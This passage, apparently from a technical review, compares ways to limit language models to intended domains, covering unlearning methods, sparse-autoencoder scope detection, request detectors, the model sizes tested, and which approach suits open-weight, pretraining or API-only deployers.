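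Each model needs its own sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder takes that model's activations as input, but the training recipe can be reused. *ScopeSAE* (2026) applies one recipe to four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, changing only two settings, including the number of active features per token. Once trained, an autoencoder can serve every domain on its model, so the compute for this step grows only with the number of models. Running a seven-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens, one of the amounts of training data used in *ScopeSAE*, would take at most $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which is more than one Exclusive Unlearning run but much less than ten.

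A separate detector can be reused unchanged with different models. The likelihood-ratio test that Shaheen and Mendelson used for comparison scores the text of a request with a small model and its fine-tuned copy, so it can screen requests to any other model and remain in use when the company replaces that model. The company would therefore need ten detectors instead of 50.

Test questions also serve every model, and the $200,000 that WMDP's questions cost has paid for tests of a great many.

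### How large the tests have been

| Approach | Largest model | Domains or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive Unlearning | 7 billion weights | Medicine and mathematics |
| Neuron pruning for one task | 1 billion | Python |
| Expert pruning with in-domain examples | 671 billion | Six, including medicine and finance |
| Scope detection with sparse autoencoders | 9 billion | News, customer requests and others |
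| Training to accept or reject requests | 8 billion | Ten kinds of task |
| UNDO on hazardous knowledge | 2 billion | Biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Four, or 20 story topics in a tiny model |

Nobody appears to have tested a retain-only unlearning method on a model with more than ten billion weights. Expert pruning has been used on much larger models, but Dong and colleagues measured accuracy, not safety. There is even less evidence on covering many combinations of model and domain. Sasaki and colleagues covered eight, from four models and two domains, and no study has covered close to the company's 50.

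Some evidence suggests that larger models are not harder to edit. Di Gennaro and colleagues applied MASC and SimNPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Before unlearning, the larger models reproduced the target answers more exactly. Afterwards, models of all sizes retained about the same amount of the target material, and the larger ones kept more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. For MASC, the fitted curve for TOFU's utility score rises from about 0.40 to 0.60 with model size. This is encouraging for forget-set methods, but the curve is based on four model sizes and one set of invented authors. A larger model has more abilities that a retain-only method could remove by mistake, so the trend could easily reverse for those methods.

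### Choosing by level of access

A deployer with open weights can use any method that edits a finished model. The choice depends mostly on whether anyone will train the model again, since further training undoes Exclusive Unlearning. Someone who plans to publish the weights should look first for a model whose developer filtered hazardous content out of the pretraining data, because repairing an unfiltered model by distillation takes far more compute.

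A developer who controls pretraining can filter out knowledge that no customer should have and put knowledge that only some customers need in removable modules. Neither method addresses dangers that nobody labelled.

A customer with only API access can't edit the weights, read activations or run a relearning test. The remaining options are a system prompt, which resists attacks poorly, and a separate detector. The detector needs varied examples of requests to reject, unless the unwanted requests look very different from the permitted ones. Roland and colleagues note that providers also have to retune refusals and classifiers for every release.

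| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Guidance needed | Cost to watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, kept private and not trained again | Exclusive Unlearning, or a probe if refusals must be easy to reverse | A retain set per domain; for a probe, requests to reject as well | Tuning and testing every combination | The ability is still in the weights |
| Open weights, to be published or trained again | A model with filtered pretraining data, or a forget-set edit followed by distillation | A forget set per hazard, a retain set and general text | Distillation and relearning tests | Hazards that nobody listed survive |
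| Control of pretraining, one version for everyone | Data filtering | A definition of each hazard and a classifier | Useful text lost to labelling errors | Users can supply the missing facts in a prompt |
| Control of pretraining, several groups of users | GRAM for special domains, with filtering for what nobody needs | Labels on at least part of the data | Engineering, and testing each configuration in use | No tests yet in production or after instruction training |
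| API only | A system prompt and a separate detector | In-scope examples, plus varied requests to reject | Wrongly refused requests, and running the detector on all traffic | The provider's model keeps every ability |
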